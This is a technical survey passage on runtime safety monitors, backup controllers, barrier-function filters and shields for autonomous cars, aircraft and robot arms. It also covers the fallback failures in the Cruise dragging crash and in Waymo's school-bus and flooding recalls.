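A monitor that uses the same threshold to hand control to the backup and to return it can switch back and forth between the two controllers. Suppose the car is traveling at 15 m/s, 20 meters from the obstacle, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The gap is below the threshold of 20.8 meters, so the backup brakes. One second later, the car is moving at 9 m/s and has 8 meters left. The threshold at that speed is just under 8 meters, so the monitor would return control to the main controller, which could accelerate toward the obstacle again. The backup would still prevent a collision, but the car would keep accelerating and braking.

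The remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. In the balancing experiment, the backup took over when the instability index reached 1 and gave control back only when the index fell below 0.1. When someone pushed the rod hard, the neural network began to lose control of it, the backup brought it close to upright, and the network resumed. A larger difference between the two thresholds reduces the number of switches, but the system then spends more time under the less capable backup.

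After a push, the monitor can return control to the main controller once the system is back in a safe state, because the push is over. If the main controller still hasn't recognized an obstacle, it would be better to wait until its own plan avoids the obstacle or a person approves the change. Nesti and colleagues required an operator to confirm before a neural network could resume driving a small rover after an emergency stop. That is practical in a laboratory corridor but would often be too slow in traffic. Another way to avoid abrupt changes is to correct each command slightly instead of switching controllers.

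### The fighter jet that pulls itself up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the longest operating record of any system of this kind. It takes control of an F-16 fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground. The main controller here is the pilot, whose behavior can't be verified either.

In one training flight, a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn of more than 8g (eight times the force of gravity). Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds and was less than four seconds from impact. The system rolled it upright and pulled it into a 5g climb.

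The FAA VAIL project's *gcas introduction* divides a ground collision avoidance system into a monitor and an avoidance controller. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with an onboard database of ground elevations. If a collision is very likely, the monitor signals the avoidance controller to pull up.

The system has to wait as long as possible because fighter pilots often fly low and dive toward the ground on purpose. Shapiro lists its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a sudden 5g climb at the wrong moment could cause an accident, for example in close formation.

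The last safe moment to take over depends on how much height the aircraft needs to recover. For example, a jet diving at 200 m/s at an angle of 45 degrees loses about 290 meters in a 5g pull-up at constant speed. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 140 meters. The system would then have to act at about 430 meters above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the aircraft's estimated position. A system that can choose among several escape maneuvers can wait longer, until the last of them is about to become impossible.

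In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. Even if the tests were representative, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 560. The system entered service in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, written around 2019, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, says that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will also put it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

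These figures show that the system saves lives, but neither Shapiro nor Lockheed Martin reports how often it pulled up needlessly in service or failed to prevent a crash. The system's task is also easier than that of a monitor in a car, because the ground doesn't move and engineers can map it in advance.

### Tests with learned controllers

Nesti and colleagues applied the method to two machines controlled by neural networks. They ran the network in one part of a computer and the monitor and backup in another, with software that kept the two parts separate. For the balancing rod, the monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and also checked whether the network's latest command had arrived, so the backup could take over if the network was late or wrong. Checking for lateness was sensible because, in 10,000 measurements, the slowest complete cycle took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the limit of 4.

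Their rover drove itself along a corridor of about 20 meters. The monitor divided the space in front of the rover into three zones. It limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the next, and stopped the rover in the closest one. The rover did not hit a wall even when the group made it drive straight at one at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor kept the rover within its speed limits, and the rover finished the course.

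These demonstrations included too few runs to estimate a failure rate. The group also made the side zones smaller than the front one, because larger ones would have stopped the rover constantly in a corridor only two meters wide. They considered this safe partly because the network could not normally command more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover still avoided the walls, although its protection at the sides had depended on the network, which the monitor was supposed to guard against.

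A monitor also protects only against the harms its designers include in its checks. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave simulated cars faulty instructions that caused no immediate collision, such as skipping a required stop, entering a restricted area or taking a route too long for the remaining fuel. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety caught none of these faults, and 44% of trips succeeded, the same as with no monitor. A second monitor also predicted whether the car could still complete its trip within the rules. It detected faults in 59% of runs and raised the success rate to 73%.

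The stopping-distance rule has the same weakness with closed but empty freeway lanes. To keep a car out of them, designers would have to count closed lanes as obstacles, and the monitor would have to recognize those lanes reliably.

Interest in the method has grown as more robots and vehicles use large general-purpose models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an October 2026 research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, makes Simplex the layer that protects such systems while they operate. Under this plan, engineers would prove properties of the smaller parts around the large model instead of trying to prove that the model itself is correct.

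### When both controllers miss the same obstacle

The switching rule depends on an accurate measurement of the gap. If the main controller and the monitor rely on the same perception software, and it misses a parked truck, the monitor may calculate the gap to a building 100 meters behind the truck. The gap will then seem large enough, and the backup will never take over. Nesti and colleagues' rover had a similar weakness. The same software reduced each lidar scan to three distances and sent them to both the neural network and the monitor, so an error at that step would have affected both.

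Perception errors of this kind have killed people. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined four fatal crashes involving automated driving for which investigators had published reports. In three, the software did not detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a roadside crash barrier in the vehicle's path. In the fourth, the Uber crash in Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of the woman. A better backup controller that used the same perception would not have prevented any of these crashes.

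An early answer was to apply Simplex to perception itself. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, used model cars tracked by an external camera. The vision software sometimes mistook one car for another or got a car's location wrong, and the cars collided. Crenshaw improved the software until it reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. Crenshaw also made it report its confidence, so that a car would stop if its location was uncertain. This confidence check helps only with errors that lower the software's confidence.

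Bansal and colleagues instead gave the monitor its own obstacle detector. In their design, Perception Simplex, a neural network drives the car as usual, while a much simpler program separately takes the lidar measurements, removes the points that belong to the ground, and groups the rest into obstacles by their geometry. The program doesn't learn from data or identify what the obstacles are. The group shows mathematically that a car can avoid a collision without knowing what an obstacle is, since it only has to stay out of the space that obstacles occupy. Leaving out classification also avoids the fault that made Uber's software discard its tracking history. The program took 40 milliseconds to process a large lidar scan on a single processor core, so it doesn't have to share a graphics processor with neural networks.

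Because the program is simple, the group could work out what it is certain to detect. An obstacle of height y at a distance x is within this range if:

y ≥ kx + c

where k and c depend on the lidar and the program's settings. This sets a safe speed for the car. Suppose k is 0.01 and c is 10 cm. The program would be certain to detect an obstacle half a meter high from 40 meters away, and one 30 cm high from 20 meters. With a response time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the car could safely drive at about 21 m/s if every obstacle was at least half a meter high, but only at about 15 m/s if some were as low as 30 cm. If the program finds an obstacle that the neural network has missed and the car is getting too close, the car brakes to a stop.

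### Letting the two sides share information

Perception Simplex often stops a car that is in no danger, because the simple program can't tell which lane an obstacle is in. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Synergistic Simplex* by letting the simple program and the main system exchange information.

First, the safety program can send the main controller the location of an obstacle that the controller missed and request a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and brakes otherwise. Second, the safety program can use the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores those farther to the side.

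The second change breaks a basic rule of safety engineering, to keep unverified information out of the safety program. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable under certain conditions. The lane estimate and the neural network's obstacle detection must not depend on each other's results, so that a missed obstacle does not make the lane estimate wrong and the safety program can still detect the obstacle. The safety program also must not use anything that the obstacle detection depends on, such as an earlier image-processing step, because one error there could make both wrong.

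The group tested the lane information in CARLA, the driving simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the neural network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each result comes from ten runs:

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
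| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 | 7 |

Both safety designs prevented every collision. When the obstacle was in the next lane, Perception Simplex stopped the car in nine out of ten runs even though the lane ahead was clear. Lane information reduced this to three. Completed trips took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the neural network alone, because the car slowed as it passed the obstacle.

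Since the neural network in this test could not accept new instructions, the group tested the requests for a new plan in another simulator, nuPlan. In 29 of 39 runs, the car got past an obstacle in its lane instead of stopping. This worked only if the planner began to change lanes early enough. The group has not yet tested both kinds of exchange together.

The lane information makes the car less safe if the lane estimate and the obstacle detection fail at the same time. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error leads to a dangerous action, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the safety program. If both have failed, the chance of a dangerous action is:

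f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁)

If each of the three chances is 50%, the result is 62.5%, compared with 50% for Perception Simplex and 75% for the neural network alone. Bansal and colleagues point out that neither design guarantees safety when the lane estimate is wrong, since the car could then drift into oncoming traffic.

How much this matters depends on how often the lane estimate and the obstacle detections fail together. In the CARLA test, a single neural network produced both from the same camera and lidar data. Neither is used to compute the other, which satisfies the group's definition of independence, but glare or an unfamiliar road layout could still affect both. Construction zones are a likely example, because cones can lead traffic across the painted lanes near unusual vehicles and barriers. The experiments can't show how common such failures are, since the group assumed that the lane estimate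 was correct and tested only in clear daylight without traffic.

Both designs also assume that the sensors work and that data arrive on time. The CARLA tests used only two lidar scans a second, and at that half-second interval the car in the earlier example needs an extra 8 meters. A real car would probably need more frequent scans to avoid taking over from the neural network too early. The only fallback is to brake, which can be the wrong choice on a freeway or a railroad crossing.

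The most restrictive assumption is that obstacles stand still. The guarantee also holds for a vehicle that is moving away, because the gap grows. Bansal and colleagues therefore suggest that the method could suit highways with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The guarantee doesn't cover anything that crosses the car's path or comes toward it. The woman in Tempe was walking across the road, so neither design would have guaranteed her safety, even though the 2022 paper cites that crash as a reason such a system is necessary.

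## Can unsafe actions be corrected before they are carried out?

A *safety filter* checks each action that the main controller proposes and changes it only as much as needed to keep the system safe. Unlike Simplex, which switches to a different controller when danger is close, a filter leaves the main controller in charge. For example, if a robot arm's next move would bring its elbow too close to a glass, the filter can bend the path slightly and let the hand continue toward its target. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a filter protects the system even if no monitor has raised an alarm, because it checks every command.

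To do this, the filter has to calculate which actions are safe. It can use a formula for the remaining safety margin, a map of the states from which the system can still avoid harm, or a set of logical rules.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A *control barrier function*, h(x), measures the safety margin when the system is in state x. It is positive when the system is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter permits an action only if the margin's rate of change meets this condition:

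dh/dt ≥ −k·h(x)

where k is a positive constant that the designers choose. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. A system that starts with a positive margin and always meets the condition therefore never crosses the boundary.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 2 meters from a person and is 12 meters away, so its margin is 10 meters. If k is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 m/s. At a distance of 4 meters, the limit is 1 m/s. The filter must also account for the age of its measurements. If the 12-meter measurement is 0.3 seconds old and the robot may have moved 1.5 meters closer since then, the filter must use a margin of 8.5 meters, which lowers the limit to 4.25 m/s.

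The person's movement also counts toward the speed limit. If the person walks toward the robot at 1.5 m/s, the robot may approach at only 3.5 m/s instead of the original 5 m/s. Once the margin is down to 2 meters, the two may approach each other at no more than 1 m/s, so the robot has to back away at at least 0.5 m/s.

The filter then finds the permitted action closest to the proposed one, u₀:

minimize ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −k·h(x)

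If the main controller proposes moving at 6 m/s toward the person and 3 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed toward the person to 5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. For many robots, finding this correction is a *quadratic program*, a type of problem a computer can solve in milliseconds. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) combined safety conditions and performance goals in one such program, with cars in mind.

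A larger k lets the robot approach faster but requires harder braking. A robot that follows the limit exactly slows down at a rate of k times its speed, which is 2.5 m/s² in the example. If k were 1, the robot could approach at 10 m/s but would have to brake at 10 m/s². If its brakes are too weak for that, no available action meets the condition, so the program has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check for such conflicts in advance, but only for systems with linear equations of motion.

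*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the action must also directly affect the margin's rate of change. A car's brakes change its speed immediately but its distance from an obstacle only later, so the filter can't use the brakes to meet a condition on distance alone. One remedy is to define the margin as the distance from the obstacle minus the stopping distance, which responds to the brakes immediately.

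### Finding the states from which harm is unavoidable

A formula for h is hard to write when the danger is more complicated than being too close to something. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot picking up an open bag of candy. If it yanks the bottom of the bag up too quickly, the candy will spill whatever the robot does next, even though none has spilled yet. *Reachability analysis* finds all such states by working backward from the failures.

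It assigns each state a value:

V(x) = min { ℓ(x), maxₐ min_d V(x′) }

where ℓ(x) is the current margin, a is the system's action, d is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and x′ is the next state. V is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it always acts as well as possible and the disturbance is always as bad as possible. If V is negative, the system may be unable to avoid harm. The remaining states form the largest possible recoverable set, since they assume the best possible backup controller. A filter can switch to the safest action when V gets close to zero, or use V as a barrier function and make smaller corrections earlier.

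The standard method calculates V at every point of a grid, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, a car described by its position and heading needs one million points (100³). Adding speed and steering angle raises this to 10 billion. A robot arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would need 10²⁸, far more than any computer can store.

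Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but the proof does not cover the approximation. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) describe the same limitation in their filter for industrial systems. A learned version runs faster, but the formal guarantee covers only the exact version.

### Blocking actions with logical rules

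A *shield* blocks actions that could lead a system to break a written rule. A rule can cover a single state or a sequence of events, such as "whenever the first signal rises, the second must rise within five steps." *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes how software turns such rules into a game between the system and its environment. The shield allows every action that leaves the system able to keep the rules forever, whatever the environment does.

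Suppose a delivery robot uses one unit of battery per step and must never run out of power away from its charger. It is 10 steps from the charger and has 11 units left. Another step away would leave it 11 steps from the charger with 10 units, so the shield blocks that step, even though the battery would last another 10 steps. The shield can either give the main controller a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the controller has chosen it.

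An experiment by Tsai and Hariri shows why a shield has to look ahead. In their simulated trips with faulty instructions, a monitor that checked only whether the car was breaking a rule at that moment detected faults in 41% of runs but did not raise the success rate, because it often stepped in too late to save the trip. A monitor that predicted the consequences of each instruction did raise the success rate, and it took only 0.08 milliseconds per step.

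Shields work best with a limited list of possible actions, as in games and some software agents. For a large environment, the table of safe actions can take too long to compute and need too much memory. Könighofer and colleagues also describe a method that checks only the next few steps while the system is running. Its computing time has no upper limit, so it suits systems that can safely wait for the answer, but not a moving car.

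If no action is completely safe, a *probabilistic shield* blocks any action whose chance of keeping the rules is below a threshold. Designers can accept more risk for better performance by lowering the threshold, but the shield no longer rules out a violation.

### Driving rules and assumptions about other drivers

A car on public roads could hardly move if it had to stay safe whatever other drivers did. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore limits which actions by other drivers the car must allow for. Their method, *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS), gives formulas for principles such as keeping a safe distance, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is blocked. When a situation becomes dangerous under these formulas, the car must respond in a prescribed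 way, such as by braking at or above a minimum rate.

The minimum distance to the car ahead is:

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to a before it responds and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than c. If both cars are traveling at 20 m/s and ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², the required gap is about 40 meters.

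This gap is too short if the assumptions are wrong. The rear car needs about 45 meters if the front car can brake at 10 m/s², and about 65 if the front car hits a parked truck and stops almost instantly. Designers could always require 65 meters, but other drivers would keep moving into the gap. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that such models should consider, but doesn't set their values.

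If all road users followed the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and its assumptions held, there would be no collisions. In real traffic, the guarantee is only that a car following RSS will not cause one. Another driver can still hit it, and the formulas depend on perception software for every position and speed.

### Guarding vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models have no built-in mechanism to keep a robot from hitting things. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, the first filter to apply control barrier functions to such a model. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, a detector locates it, and the software encloses the object and the robot's hand in separate ellipsoids. The filter then corrects each movement so that the ellipsoids don't touch.

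Later filters cover more of the arm. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, protect the gripper, wrist and forearm and track the hazard as it moves. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and anything it is holding, against all the obstacles the sensors detect. Each group tested its filter in simulation with the model π0.5:

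| Filter | Attempts without a collision | Tasks completed | Computing time per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% | 0.36 ms |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, moving hazards | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 2.2 ms |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 8.5 ms |

The added delay is small. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's system, one run of π0.5 takes 177 milliseconds, so the filter can correct every move in a chunk while the model is still working from an old image. The times don't cover the same work, though, because Wilkinson and colleagues' figure includes recalculating the safety function across a three-dimensional grid of the whole workspace. This takes 6.5 milliseconds with 3 cm cells but over two seconds with 0.5 cm cells, so they use a coarse grid everywhere and a finer one around the task.

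The filters sometimes help the robot finish its task, because a robot that knocks something over may block its own way. But fewer collisions don't always mean more completed tasks. When Wilkinson and colleagues ran AEGIS under their own test conditions, the robot had about three times as many collisions with AEGIS as with their filter, yet it safely completed 54% of tasks with AEGIS and 52% with theirs. In tasks with varying target objects, their filter cut the completion rate from 49.5% to 39% but raised the rate of safe completion from 21% to 38%.

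Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested a real robot arm on four tabletop tasks. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter, compared with 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 attempts with the filter and 13 without. The reduction in contact is large even for so few attempts, but the difference in completed tasks could easily be due to chance.

### Learning from images what is unsafe

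A geometric filter can't prevent a spill, because no simple distance describes it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy instead had people label camera images as safe or failed. Their software learned a *world model*, which predicts how the scene will change after each action. It then used an approximate reachability analysis inside that model to learn which actions lead to a spill, without causing more spills on the real robot. In a simulated task among objects that could topple, their filter reduced failures by 63.6%.

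That filter switches to its own safest action whenever V gets too low, which can stop the robot from finishing. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, compared switching with smaller corrections on a real arm picking up the bag of candy. They had trained the main controller on both safe and unsafe demonstrations and ran 60 trials with each method:

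| Method | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Small corrections | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With switching, every run that would have ended in a spill stalled instead. Small corrections worked better, but only after the group changed the training so that V varied smoothly. With ordinary safe-or-failed labels, V stayed high until the last moment and then dropped, so the filter couldn't distinguish a slightly risky action from a safe one. The improved filter evaluated 7,600 possible actions in about 10 milliseconds.

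*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested whether learned models can make this kind of comparison in general. The robot's model proposed 16 sequences of moves, and a filter chose the one with the fewest predicted violations, such as pushing the wrong object. When an exact copy of the simulator made the predictions, the share of safe attempts on one set of tasks rose from 70.5% to 94%.

Learned models did much worse. They recognized dangerous situations well, but a version that wasn't given the proposed action did so equally well. When Bolla compared safe and unsafe actions in the same situation, the learned models ranked the safe one higher only 55–56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A high detection score therefore doesn't show that a filter can choose a safe correction. The models were trained on few situations with both safe and unsafe options, so better training data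 might help. The exact simulator is too slow to use instead. It took 5 to 8 seconds when the first proposal was unsafe, while the robot carries out each decision in a quarter of a second.

### What the guarantees leave out

A proof about a filter applies to a mathematical model of the machine, but the real machine may slip, respond late or carry a heavier load than the model assumes. *Physical AI* warns that guarantees for continuous control don't automatically apply when a computer issues commands at intervals or with a delay. If a robot approaches a stationary obstacle at the permitted limit and holds that speed, it uses up its safety margin in 1/k seconds, where k sets how fast the filter lets the margin shrink. Hu and colleagues set k to 10 per second, as did Agarwal and Raghunathan, which gives 0.1 seconds. Their filters run every 0.05 seconds, so a single missed check could bring the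 robot to the boundary.

The proof also covers only the hazards in the model. Hu and colleagues guarantee that the robot's hand will not hit the obstacle if the software has picked the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the hand and the obstacle. The collisions that still occurred in their tests came mostly from wrong or badly measured obstacles, and sometimes from parts of the arm that the filter didn't cover. In one of Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name in six of 624 attempts, and the filter protected a different object. Filters that learn from images have a similar limit. According to *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), they assume that the model's internal description of the scene contains whatever matters for safety. An ordinary camera image, for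 example, may not show that a pan is hot.

Sensor errors weaken the protection further. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's hardest tracking test, the robot disturbed the hazard in 46% of attempts without the filter, 30% when the filter used only the hazard's starting position, and 22% when it tracked the hazard. Even with perfect information about the hazard, the robot disturbed it in 18% of attempts, so better perception alone would not have prevented most of the remaining disturbances. Bolla's filter was more sensitive to these errors. Position errors of about 3 millimeters removed 70% of its benefit on one set of tasks and 34% on another.

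### What extra caution costs

Designers can add a margin for known errors, like the 1.5 meters in the example of the robot and the person. If they can set a reliable upper limit on the errors, the guarantee holds again. But the margin always applies, even when the measurements are accurate. In the example, it makes the robot 15% slower, and in a narrow corridor it could stop the robot from passing.

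A filter can instead estimate its errors while it runs and become more cautious only when necessary. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compares the world model's predictions with what the camera then shows. The larger the recent errors, the wider the range of possible states the filter considers, and it judges each action by the worst of them. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Earlier filters let it hit an obstacle, while the new one steered it away in time. One of the earlier filters watched for disagreement among several learned models, but they all made the same wrong prediction.

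This approach needs some time to observe the error, so it protects the car less if the slippery area begins right in front of the obstacle. Its guarantee also covers how often the prediction errors exceed the allowed range, not how often the car crashes. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) describe a related filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* and call its guarantee "soft" for a similar reason.

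Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe addresses hazards that are missing from the training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show what can otherwise go wrong. Their world model had never seen a car enter a certain forbidden area, and when the car drove in, the model predicted that it would suddenly reappear somewhere safe. Their filter steers away from states where several learned predictors disagree, with a threshold calibrated on normal data. They tested it on a simulated arm pulling a block from a stack:

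| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Completed safely | Steps the filter changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| Known dangers only | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7% |
| Also unfamiliar states | 20% | 8% | 72% | 38% |
| Also states with any high uncertainty | 18% | 28% | 54% | 51% |

Avoiding unfamiliar states prevented a third of the remaining failures and still let the arm finish slightly more tasks, although the filter intervened five times as often. The last version also avoided states that were merely random. It prevented few additional failures, and the arm completed fewer tasks safely than with no filter.

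Filters block some safe actions because they can't tell safe situations from dangerous ones precisely enough. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared filters that missed the same share of hazards. One that learned its own description of the scene from safety labels alone blocked about half as many safe actions as one that used the planner's description.

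Corrections can also cause problems later in the task. Choosing the nearest safe action may leave a robot stuck beside an obstacle, because each small correction prevents a collision but none leads the robot around the obstacle. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore makes the filter favor safe actions that follow a route past the obstacle. A correction can also move the robot into a position that was not in its model's training data. Hu and colleagues' robot avoided an obstacle by moving unusually high, then failed to find its way back to the task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by training the model on more varied demonstrations.

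Sometimes none of the proposed actions is safe. On one set of tasks, Bolla found that when the first proposal was unsafe, none of 64 proposals was safe in 43% of cases. Bolla's filter then tried lifting the arm, or lifting it and moving it away from the nearest object. Most of the filter's benefit came from having these two movements available. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter has no such fallback, so if its optimization problem has no solution, the robot carries out the original, possibly unsafe action.

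## What if stopping is dangerous and human help is slow?

When a driverless car can't continue safely, its usual last resort is to stop. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the stable state, often a stop, that the vehicle should reach in that case. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the standard requires less than the name suggests. The vehicle must reach a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but this need not be the least risky option available.

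Under the J3016 standard, a level 4 vehicle handles its own failures, while a level 3 vehicle relies on a person to take over. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as handling a failure. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for advice when a human driver would not pause there.

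A *fail-safe* system goes to a harmless state when something breaks, like an elevator that clamps its brakes. A *fail-operational* system keeps working, often with reduced ability, until it can stop somewhere suitable. Aircraft must do this because they can't stop in the air. On a freeway, both approaches carry risk. A car traveling at 30 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² stops in 10 seconds, but it may then be hit from behind if it is in a fast lane. If it slows to 15 m/s and drives to an exit a kilometer away, its sensors, steering and brakes must keep working for more than a minute, so it needs backup equipment that survives the first failure.

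Companies generally plan for the second approach on fast roads. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that if a truck's request for help went unanswered, the truck would carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. But a car can make mistakes while pulling over, since that is also a driving task.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. According to Koopman's reconstruction, she entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided the impact, but the taxi braked too late and hit her at 18.6 mph. It ran over her and stopped with her underneath.

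The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because one wheel was slipping against her legs, which triggered a reduced driving mode. The software never recognized that someone was under the car, even though a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Without the wheel slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

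After a collision, the car could either stay where it was or pull out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between these responses using features such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. It mistook this collision for a side impact and chose to pull over. The engineering firm Exponent also found that the car was wrong about its own location, as Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports. The fallback thus depended on the same understanding of the car's surroundings that had just failed.

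Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before it moved again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same recommendation and adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging. The car's actual pause was too short for any remote worker to intervene. Waymo's collision alerts take about a tenth of a second just to reach its staff, twice as long as the Cruise car stood still.

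A Waymo car that had been traveling at 17 mph hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and that a remote worker called 911 and later directed it to the curb. After a car hits a pedestrian on a city street, moving is usually more dangerous than staying put, even though the stopped car blocks the lane. On a fast road, however, another vehicle could hit the stopped car.

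Cruise changed its software so that the car would have stayed still in the October crash. It estimated that the old version could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would cover that distance in 2.5 to 25 weeks.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging. An investigation that Cruise commissioned and filed with the state found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video but had not pointed out the dragging (Cruise, 2024). It also found that poor internet connections had probably disrupted some of the showings.

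### Slowing without stopping, and stopping too briefly

In 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars whose fallback on flooded roads was too weak. On April 20, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, and it slowed down but kept driving. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, this could happen on higher-speed roads. A car that slows down must use the extra time to find out whether it can get through, and stop if it can't.

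The same day, Waymo made an interim fix that used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This limits where and when the cars drive but doesn't improve how they respond to a flood, so it offers no protection where nobody expects one.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a recall of 3,067 Waymo cars, some of which stopped correctly for school buses and then set off too early. The cars' software included a rule to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users would do. The software then treated some cars waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and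 it installed new software in November.

Each rule was defensible by itself, but the goal of clearing the road should not have overridden the reason for stopping. A stop needs a condition for ending it, just as a backup controller needs one for handing back control. Here, the bus's signals should have determined when the stop ended.

Asking a person doesn't always solve the problem. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on January 12, 2026, after the software fix, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No," and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed, and nobody was hurt. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event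 involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on March 25.

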